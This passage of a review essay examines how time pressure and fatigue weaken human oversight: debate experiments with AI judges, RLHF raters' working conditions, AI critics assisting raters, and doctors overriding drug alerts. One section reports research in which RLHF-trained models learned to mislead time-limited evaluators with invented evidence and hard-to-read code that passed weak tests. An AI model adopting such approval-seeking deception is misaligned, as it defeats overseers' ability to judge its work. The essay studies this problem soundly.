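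Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered from their own knowledge where they could and otherwise accepted the assistant's answers. This strategy takes little time, which would suit a busy operator. It works only while people know things the system does not, so the benefit should shrink as systems improve. The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, because people ask more about questions they find hard. In the reading task, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

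In their first experiment, the researchers used questions that participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each of them four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 but not search the web. They knew it was right most of the time, and it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. A tutorial taught them ways to cross-examine the system, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. The median participant spent 18 minutes on the tutorial and about seven minutes on each question, and everyone received £18.16.

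Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the system. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its original answer. Half of the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before they began. This group did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, but its overall accuracy, 73% compared with 69% for the others, was not significantly higher.

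Overall accuracy doesn't show how well the participants did as overseers. Each of them faced one wrong answer from the system, and 72 of the 192 got that question right, a hit rate of 37.5%. The overall accuracy implies that they rejected, or would not commit to, about 18% of the system's right answers. Those rates give a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.6, compared with 2.5 for the imaginary reviewer of 200 outputs a day. Even 0.6 slightly overstates their ability, since in 20 of the 72 cases the system had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Someone who accepted every answer would have been more accurate and finished in seconds, but would have caught none of the errors. Whether seven minutes of questioning is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

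The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had completed a smaller version of the task promptly and conscientiously. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online while recording their screens. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. They earned $17.50 per question, and later participants also earned $15 for each right answer.

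The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. Another ten people, who did the same research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone among the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores in the main groups were much closer to the system's 75%. Seeing its answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

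Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people took each confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. For example, an answer about a contract may state the general rule correctly but misapply it, and someone who looks up the rule will find it confirmed. Twenty minutes and a cash bonus did not prevent this. More time therefore helps an overseer only if they use some of it to look for evidence against the answer.

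The list of points to check may even have hurt performance. In the first wave, participants who had the list did slightly worse than those who didn't, 72% against 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points would help a non-expert, and the researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that following the points divided participants' attention. The difference disappeared in the second wave, but that wave was smaller, and the researchers had changed both the pay and the instructions.

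Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

### How selection removes the busy operator

These judges mostly lacked knowledge of the subject, but they had far more time than many overseers have at work, and the researchers took steps to keep them attentive.

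| Experiment | Judges | Work per judge | Pay | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19, mostly university debaters | About 22 sessions over six months, no time limit | Hourly wage | 84% right in debate, 74% in consultancy |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 crowdworkers | Four questions, about 7 minutes each | £18.16 | 71% right, against 75% for the AI alone |
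| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 106 vetted freelancers | 48 questions over several weeks, about 20 minutes each | $17.50 per question, plus bonuses for some | 73% right with a list of checks, 74% without |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 crowdworkers, 92 in the main debate group | One debate or consultancy | Average of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, by experiment | From 41.3% to 57.6% right after debate |
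| Liu and colleagues | 369 crowdworkers | One debate in a session of about 15 minutes | $4.50, plus $0.50 if right | Shift of 8.6 points towards the manipulative side |

Some experiments screened judges by their approval rate on Prolific, which is the share of a worker's past work that clients accepted. Carro and colleagues required 95%, Recchia and colleagues 97% in their first experiment, and Liu and colleagues 100%. These cut-offs favour people with a record of following instructions. An employer may also hire for conscientiousness, but cannot dismiss everyone whose work a client has ever rejected.

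The experiments also controlled how quickly people judged. Liu and colleagues showed the turns of a debate one at a time, and a judge could move on only after a minimum viewing time. They excluded 31 of 400 people from the analysis because they still read faster than 400 words a minute or failed a question about the story. Recchia and colleagues replaced participants who averaged less than two minutes per question. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished very quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the groups. A moderator who skims because the queue is long would fail checks like these, although the way their employer has set up the job may leave them no other choice.

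Bonuses for accuracy, which many jobs do not offer, give judges a reason to be careful, but there is little sign that the bonuses changed the results. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half the participants knew they could earn £6 if an AI system improved by imitating their questioning. They did no better than the other half, and nobody earned the money.

People who judge a single debate also have no time to grow tired, bored or used to approving. Carro and colleagues chose this design so that one debate could not influence the verdict on the next. In a job, earlier cases do influence later verdicts, and after fifty sound outputs a reviewer may expect the next one to be sound too. People who judge only one debate also lack the practice that a regular reviewer would have.

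Someone who reviews 200 outputs in an eight-hour day has 144 seconds for each. Reading 600 words of debate at 250 words a minute takes all of that time and leaves none to think. At seven minutes per question, a reviewer could get through 68 items a day, and at 20 minutes, 24.

### What the filters are for

The researchers had good reasons for these choices. If someone clicks through a debate without reading it, their verdict doesn't show whether debate works, and enough such verdicts would hide a real effect. The same filters applied to everyone in an experiment, so they did not favour one method over another. An experiment with careful judges also sets an upper limit on what to expect from a method, since one that fails with them is unlikely to succeed with people who have less time.

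The distortion may also be modest. Suppose that a quarter of an unscreened group guesses at random and the rest judge as well as Michael and colleagues' participants. Accuracy would fall from 84% to 75.5% in debate and from 74% to 68% in consultancy, so debate would still lead, by 7.5 points instead of ten. But hurried people seldom guess at random. When they know what the system recommends, they may accept it even when it is wrong. In a debate, they might favour the longer or more technical speech.

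Crowdworkers are also not expert evaluators in the full sense. Of the 116 people in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, including the ten who worked unaided, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law. A nurse or programmer who checks AI output at work often knows the subject much better than these judges did. The experiments may therefore underestimate what busy operators can do with their knowledge and overestimate the time they have to use it.

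Filters do not guarantee full attention either. Recchia and colleagues list uneven effort as a limitation of their first experiment, and thought seven minutes per question might have been too short. Crowdworkers paid a flat fee also have a reason to hurry, because they earn more per hour by finishing early. In the second experiment, at least one of the carefully chosen freelancers handed the work to someone else, which the rules allowed.

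Michael and colleagues did take the judge's time into account. Their debates were 68% as long as their consultancies, so debate might even suit a judge with little time better than a long conversation with one adviser. It would not suit that judge better than reading a single answer and approving it, which is what many systems in use require people to do.

### Whether anyone has varied the workload

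None of these experiments varied the judges' workload, gave them other duties, or followed them through a full shift. As these papers describe them, the earlier debate studies did not either, so how these conditions affect judging appears to be an open question. One reason to expect an effect is a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), cited by Recchia and colleagues, which found that mental load makes automation bias worse.

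Some experiments have limited judges' time to keep them ignorant, as Bowman and colleagues did with a five-minute reading limit. Michael and colleagues describe an experiment by Parrish and colleagues (2022) in which judges had 90 seconds with a passage and then saw one or two turns of debate. The debate brought no significant improvement. This experiment came closest to testing a hurried judge, but it limited only the time judges had with the passage, not with the arguments. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges may have learned more from skimming the passage than from the debaters.

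To test whether debate's lead over consultancy survives a heavier workload, an experiment would need to vary the oversight method and the workload together. Some judges might have two minutes per debate and others ten, some might see one debate and others a hundred, and some might have to answer messages while judging. Michael and colleagues needed 250 sessions to detect a ten-point gap. Showing with the same confidence that a heavy workload removes the gap would take about 1,000 sessions, and showing that it halves the gap would take about 4,000.

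An easier first step would be to analyze existing data. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, each freelancer did about 16 hours of research in all and received the 48 questions in their own random order. Comparing accuracy on the early and late questions would show whether it fell or improved as the work went on. But the freelancers could stop for a day whenever they liked, so even steady accuracy would not show how people judge in the eighth hour of a shift.

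## The raters who supply human feedback for training

Raters do much the same work as the judges in those experiments, but developers use their verdicts to train models.

### From a rating to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has three stages, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. The developer first trains a language model on examples of prompts and good responses. Raters then compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce outputs with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. The reward model replaces the raters in this final stage because nobody could rate that many outputs by hand.

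The reward model learns its scores by predicting the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If raters choose A 80% of the time, training pushes the scores towards a gap of about 1.39.

A rater's haste affects the process at the second stage. The data record which output the rater chose, but not whether the choice was a guess or a considered judgment. Timestamps are often available, but according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the datasets researchers can study usually lack information about time on task, breaks and workload.

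### Random slips and shared shortcuts

Suppose raters who read carefully prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 80% of the time. If one rating in ten is a random click, that share falls to 77%, and the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21. The correct answer still gets the higher score, and collecting more ratings makes that result more certain.

Now suppose that half the ratings come from people in a hurry, who 90% of the time pick whichever answer cites statistics. When only the wrong answer cites statistics, the correct one wins 45% of comparisons. More ratings would only make the reward model more likely to score the wrong answer higher. In the third stage, the language model could raise its score by adding statistics, true or not.

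Quality checks based on agreement may not reveal this shortcut, since raters who all use it will agree with each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging doesn't remove even independent errors if they tend in the same direction, so the bias can persist without raters influencing one another.

### Higher approval without better answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training of this kind makes a model better at its task or only better at winning approval. They distinguished three rewards. The true reward depends on whether an output is correct, and the human reward depends on whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct. In training, the model received only the third, the proxy reward, which is an automatic score meant to imitate human ratings.

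One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through the freelance website Upwork, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes per answer. The other task was to write programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and collected judgments of outputs from before and after training, without telling the evaluators which was which.

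The question-answering model was trained twice, each time with a different reward model as the proxy. A task-specific one learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and a general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbot answers. For programming, the proxy was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. A program was correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34.

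| Measure | Questions, task-specific proxy | Questions, general proxy | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Misses | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The figures for misses cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same questions. With the task-specific proxy, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

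After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent, whereas before it had sometimes started by defending one option and finished by defending the other. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on three to five tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one example, the evaluator accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the evaluator's first test.

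These evaluators had relevant skills and good reason to pay attention, but little time. Wen and colleagues trained them on practice examples and used their error rates to check their skill. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment of an answer, $1.50 for a wrong one, and $9 for a correct and fully confident judgment of a program. They used their full three minutes on the questions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending on the experiment, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

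However, the experiment does not show that hurried raters caused the problem. The judgments behind the task-specific proxy came from people who were told to do their best and had no time limit, yet misses still rose by 24.1 points, about as much as with the general proxy (23.5). The time limit applied to the people who judged the finished model. Wen and colleagues did not vary it, so we can't tell how many more errors evaluators would have caught with an hour. They found that a model trained on the true reward became more accurate and misled evaluators far less, which suggests that the proxies caused the problem.

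Later theoretical work supports the same mechanism. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Shapira and colleagues worked out when bias in raters' preferences biases the reward, and how training can then amplify sycophancy.

### Raters at work

Some paid raters have had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to documents Bloomberg saw from the period when Google's chatbot was called Bard (quoted in OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked, underpaid*). Contract workers told Bloomberg that they had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise.

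More recent accounts describe longer time limits but similar pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts a Guardian article based on interviews with ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI output for Google. Six months into the job, one rater's time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words, sometimes more. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so the cut left her roughly 13 minutes for checking instead of 28. Another rater was first told that quality mattered more than speed, but within about two months a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

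When GlobalLogic's raters disagreed about an item, they met to reach consensus. One worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their rating. Agreement reached this way makes the data look more reliable than they are, and it hides a disagreement that might have shown the developer that the item was hard to judge. In December 2024, Google also stopped letting contractors skip prompts they lacked the expertise to rate. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

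Google replied that the ratings are one of many sources it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, Google does not train reward models on them, and these raters help evaluate its systems rather than train them. Some raters did choose between two responses, which is how developers collect preference data, but the format does not show what Google did with the choices. Even if a company uses ratings only for measurement, wrong ratings could lead it to release the worse of two versions.

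*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union within the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers more than Google's contractors. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. Unpaid extra time has the opposite effect to the bonus that Wen and colleagues offered, because a rater who takes more care earns less per hour.

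More than 60% of workers said they sometimes skip tasks or pass them on because they have too little time, and 33% said they do so frequently every week. If those tasks are harder than average, time pressure also affects which items end up in the data. 46% of workers said that several times a week or more, they receive tasks they are not adequately trained for. The report's headline figure of 87% also includes people who said this happens only sometimes.

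The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The sample also included search raters and content moderators, whose work differs from comparing chatbot answers. The survey is good evidence that such conditions exist but weak evidence of how common they are. Neither the survey nor the Guardian's interviews measured how many errors the raters made.

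### Distressed and tired raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress or distressing material changes what raters prefer. They define a "rater state shift" as a sustained change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-control during the work. It becomes a "rater state confound" when the recorded preference reflects that state instead of a stable judgment of quality. For example, raters under strain might favour responses that offer immediate and intense emotional validation. If raters work under the same conditions, their preferences may all shift in the same direction.

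Their paper offers a hypothesis, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less direct evidence about people who rank outputs by preference. The same workers may move between the two kinds of task, and strain from one could then carry over to the other. Testing this properly would require records of what each rater had seen and how long they had been working, which developers seldom publish.

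Evidence of fatigue is more direct in simpler labelling work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Agreement between the students fell from 92 in the first main batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

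The researchers looked for "autopilot" labelling by measuring how often a student gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the practice batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clear for two of the three students. This is a modest sign of fatigue, since randomly ordered labels in the final dataset's proportions would average about 1.6 per run, and a change in the mix of tweets could also lengthen the runs.

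The students' speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but they did most of their speeding up before agreement dropped, and they were no quicker on the tweets they disagreed about.

Agreement was closely related to when the students worked, at 98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share similar energy levels and standards. But the later batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the students spread them over more days, so the effects of timing and a busy term are hard to separate. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy, and labelling the mood of a tweet takes much less thought than comparing two long answers.

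### Hiring specialists

One response to poor ratings is to hire people who know the subject. Software is easier to rate because a computer can check whether a program runs, whereas no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. The Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed standards for good work in their fields. Mercor, a company that recruits them, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

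The feature follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya. An advertisement for copywriting work at $45 an hour or more, three times the median wage in the American survey, led her to Mercor's website, but she found it suspicious and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she accepted an invitation to apply to Mercor. Once hired, she wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a long list of criteria for judging other answers. Each task took several hours, and someone else reviewed it afterward. A developer can reuse such a list on many outputs, which makes the hours affordable. But an error in the list would affect every score based on it, so careful review matters more here than for a single comparison.

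Specialists with hours for each task can still be tired. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and then cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening and gave her 45 minutes to sign a contract and join an introductory call. She was afraid this job would disappear too, so she worked until she had to sleep. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says these workers include people with full-time jobs who train AI systems in their off-hours, so some start after a full day's work.

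Employers may also fail to use the expertise they hire. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, then given them the same work as people without advanced degrees. One of GlobalLogic's better-paid "super raters", whose wages started at $21 an hour, had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he said he knew nothing about.

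There is little public evidence about how often specialists agree, and their pay and qualifications don't show it. In a study by Wen and colleagues, programmers who judged whether programs were correct agreed only moderately with each other (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect). Their judgments correlated less well with whether the programs were actually correct (0.49). Two experts can agree because they make the same mistake, so a developer who pays for agreement does not necessarily get accurate judgments.

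Some raters have started using AI without permission. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026), a short article about an investigation by 404 Media, has a headline accusing OpenAI's trainers of cheating with AI. If many raters consult the same model, they may all repeat its errors, and collecting more ratings cannot remove errors that raters share.

### Giving raters an AI assistant

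Developers can also give raters AI assistance openly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out faults in code. OpenAI compared it with contractors from the pool that supplied ratings for ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example, or nine to ten examples in an eight-hour day.

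Contractors with relevant experience and 50 minutes for a review caught substantially fewer of the bugs that the researchers had paid people to insert than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. These reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms, while the model found most of the faults.

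The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have marked down good answers because of the critiques. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into ratings, and they did not test whether training on the assisted ratings produces a better model.

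*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind's Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how to avoid this. Raters recruited through Prolific checked 1,918 factual sentences from Google's chatbot, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of trained fact-checkers. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority of several raters 80.6%, and an AI system with a search engine 87.7%.

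On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority answer was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI's. Using the human ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters different amounts of help with the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when the verdict was right, but worse when it was wrong. When the assistant showed only search results and quotations from websites, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where its hidden verdict was right, and did not change significantly where it was wrong (61.5% to 64.0%). With this form of help and several ratings per sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the researchers let raters from earlier rounds take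 part again.

Dividing the work this way saves a lot of human time. At the pace of the first round, one person would need about 76 hours to rate all 1,918 sentences. Rating only the 280 difficult ones, at the slower pace of raters with the evidence, would take about 19 hours. But nobody checks the other 1,638 sentences. Judging from the overall figures, the AI was wrong on about 125 of these, which is three-quarters of the errors that remained in the combined system. A language model trained on these ratings could learn to exploit the AI's confident mistakes, and no human rater would be able to notice.

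The benefit of assistance also disappeared as raters improved. In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without assistance, up from 75.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made it significantly worse. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise in unaided accuracy to practice, but the raters may also have taken more care. They spent an average of 4.6 minutes on each rating across the later round's experiments, some of which included assistance, compared with 2.4 minutes in the first round.

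## Drug alerts and reminders in hospitals and clinics

A doctor who gets a computer warning while prescribing a drug may spend three seconds on it, with a patient waiting and more warnings to come, whereas raters who check a chatbot's answers usually have minutes for each one. Researchers have studied how doctors respond to these warnings for more than two decades, longer than they have studied any other case of skilled people reviewing large numbers of machine warnings.

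In these systems, a computer checks a doctor's decision, and the doctor then judges any warning it gives. Most of the systems apply fixed rules and do not use AI. The doctor can err by dismissing a warning that should be acted on or by following one that should be ignored.

### From the rule to the click

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs, recorded allergies and sometimes test results. If the order matches a rule, a window interrupts the doctor. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, a warning about two interacting drugs describes the interaction and its possible harm, and often recommends monitoring, a different dose or stopping a drug. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or keep it by overriding the warning. Van der Sijs (2009), in *Drug Safety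 Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, describes systems that require a password or a reason before a doctor can override the most serious alerts, and others that let the doctor dismiss an alert with a click.

An alert's reason box, if it has one, typically offers a menu and a space for free text. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and the patient's previous tolerance of the drug. Some doctors chose "other" and left the space blank. The box does not show whether anyone then monitored the patient. In one case, a doctor overrode an allergy warning about the antibiotic vancomycin, saying the patient had tolerated it before, and the patient developed a rash.

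At one large academic health system, clinicians closed 67% of common pop-up alerts about inpatients in under three seconds, and 39% of those about outpatients. They kept safety alerts open for a median of 5.2 seconds. Alerts took up less than a minute of a typical clinician's month, so the main burden there was probably the interruption. Three seconds may be enough to recognise a familiar alert, so a quick click does not prove that the clinician failed to read it.

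Timing also affects how staff respond to alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* reports that doctors at an English hospital were less likely to act on reminders to assess blood clot risk when these appeared during a ward round, because staff generally did those assessments in the afternoon. It adds that the senior doctors making decisions on ward rounds often don't know about the alerts. The person who sees the warning may then lack the authority to act on it.

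### Why an override is not in itself an error

Doctors override most alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed the early research in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* and found override rates of 49% to 96%. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reported an average override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

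Many overrides are correct because the rules leave out something the doctor knows. At Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, doctors most often overrode the interaction alert for ACE inhibitors and diuretics, which both lower blood pressure. They overrode it about 281 times a month, but the warning matters only when a doctor adds an ACE inhibitor for a patient who already takes a diuretic. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes another rule that warned about two blood thinners ordered within 14 days of each other, even if the patient was not supposed to take them together.

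Doctors may also keep the prescription but take a precaution. In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, doctors mostly responded to warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm by ordering an electrocardiogram (ECG). They changed the drugs of only three of the 154 patients, all of whom had a dangerous ECG reading. A log that counted only changed prescriptions would record almost all of these responses as overrides. Logs can also overstate acceptance. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers counted some apparently accepted alerts as overrides because doctors had re-entered the same prescription within 48 hours.

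Suppose that ten of every 100 alerts call for action. A doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override the other 90. A doctor who overrode 90 at random would, on average, dismiss nine of the ten that called for action, but reviewers would still judge 81 of the 90 overrides, or 90%, to be appropriate. To tell these doctors apart, a hospital needs to know what share of the alerts that called for action each doctor acted on.

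Van der Sijs cites one study, by Oppenheim and colleagues, of dose warnings for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 68% of all alerts but only 48% of the valid ones, so they could partly tell valid warnings from invalid ones. Some of their overrides of valid alerts may also have been justified.

### How many overrides reviewers consider appropriate

Across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review, reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. In the review's tabulated results, the range was 83% to 100% for allergy alerts, 12% to 87.5% for alerts about kidney function, and 0% to 84% for drug interaction alerts. For interaction alerts, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%.

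Some of this variation arises because each research team set its own criteria. A team that accepts "will monitor" as a good reason will approve more overrides than one that looks for evidence of monitoring. The reviewers, often pharmacists, resemble expert evaluators checking a busy operator's work. They can consult guidelines and read the whole chart, but they may not know what the doctor learned by talking to the patient.

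Doctors can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. Van der Sijs had 18 hospital doctors in training enter 36 prescriptions for invented patients, then interviewed them about their choices. The prescriptions set off 13 different alerts. For 30% of the alerts, the doctors' action, reasoning or both were wrong. Some said they would monitor the patient but named the wrong thing to measure. Most of the errors came from applying a mistaken rule, so slowing down would not necessarily have helped.

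### Total work, number of alerts and uninformative alerts

People often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, a declining response to warnings as they become more numerous, repetitive or irrelevant. Researchers seldom measure it directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a measurable definition. They argue that a high override rate by itself doesn't show fatigue. If doctors had stopped paying attention to alerts altogether, they would override every type at a similar rate. Where the rates differ by type, doctors may be misjudging the importance of particular warnings. To detect fatigue, Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline.

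Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested several possible causes. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over 431,000 visits. The reminders were for things like vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so a further decline would have been hard to detect, and the results for reminders are clearer.

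| Difference between clinicians | Median | Acceptance of reminders, below the median | Acceptance of reminders, above the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 1,357 | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Reminders per visit | 3.2 | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 26.2% | 25.4% | 17.0% |

After adjusting for other differences, Ancker and colleagues found that acceptance was 30% lower in relative terms for each additional reminder per visit, for example 14% instead of 20%. A clinician who accepts 20% of 3.2 reminders acts on 0.64 per visit, while one who accepts 14% of 4.2 acts on 0.59. If the extra reminder causes the drop, adding it slightly reduces the total number that clinicians act on. However, the study compares clinicians' averages, not the same person's responses on quiet and crowded visits. Clinicians who receive more reminders may differ in other ways, such as having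 sicker patients.

Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats. The researchers used repetition as a stand-in for low information because they could not judge the relevance of more than a million alerts one by one.

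The researchers found no evidence that clinicians with more patients or visits per year accepted fewer alerts. But yearly totals don't measure how fast someone works. A part-time doctor may have few visits a year and still hurry through every one. The records held no information about time pressure, interruptions or multitasking, so the study can't show whether a doctor who is half an hour behind schedule dismisses more alerts than usual.

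Ancker and colleagues also looked for a gradual loss of response to new reminders. Only six reminders were suitable for the analysis, and only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a fall, probably because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. However, an earlier study they cite found that doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

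The right remedy depends on why doctors override alerts. Giving doctors fewer patients would reduce their total work but might not change the number of alerts per patient. Removing alerts would reduce interruptions, and better rules would make the remaining alerts more useful. Ancker and colleagues' results give more support to these last two measures, especially removing repeated alerts.

Whether a patient has taken a drug before can strongly affect whether clinicians accept an alert about it. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings, based on genetic tests, about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 96% of the warnings when the patient had no record of taking such painkillers, but 40% when the patient had taken them before. Emergency staff, whose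 work is often hurried, accepted 96% of their warnings (72 of 75), compared with 48% in family and internal medicine. Differences between their patients may explain some of that gap.

### Cutting alerts and ranking them by severity

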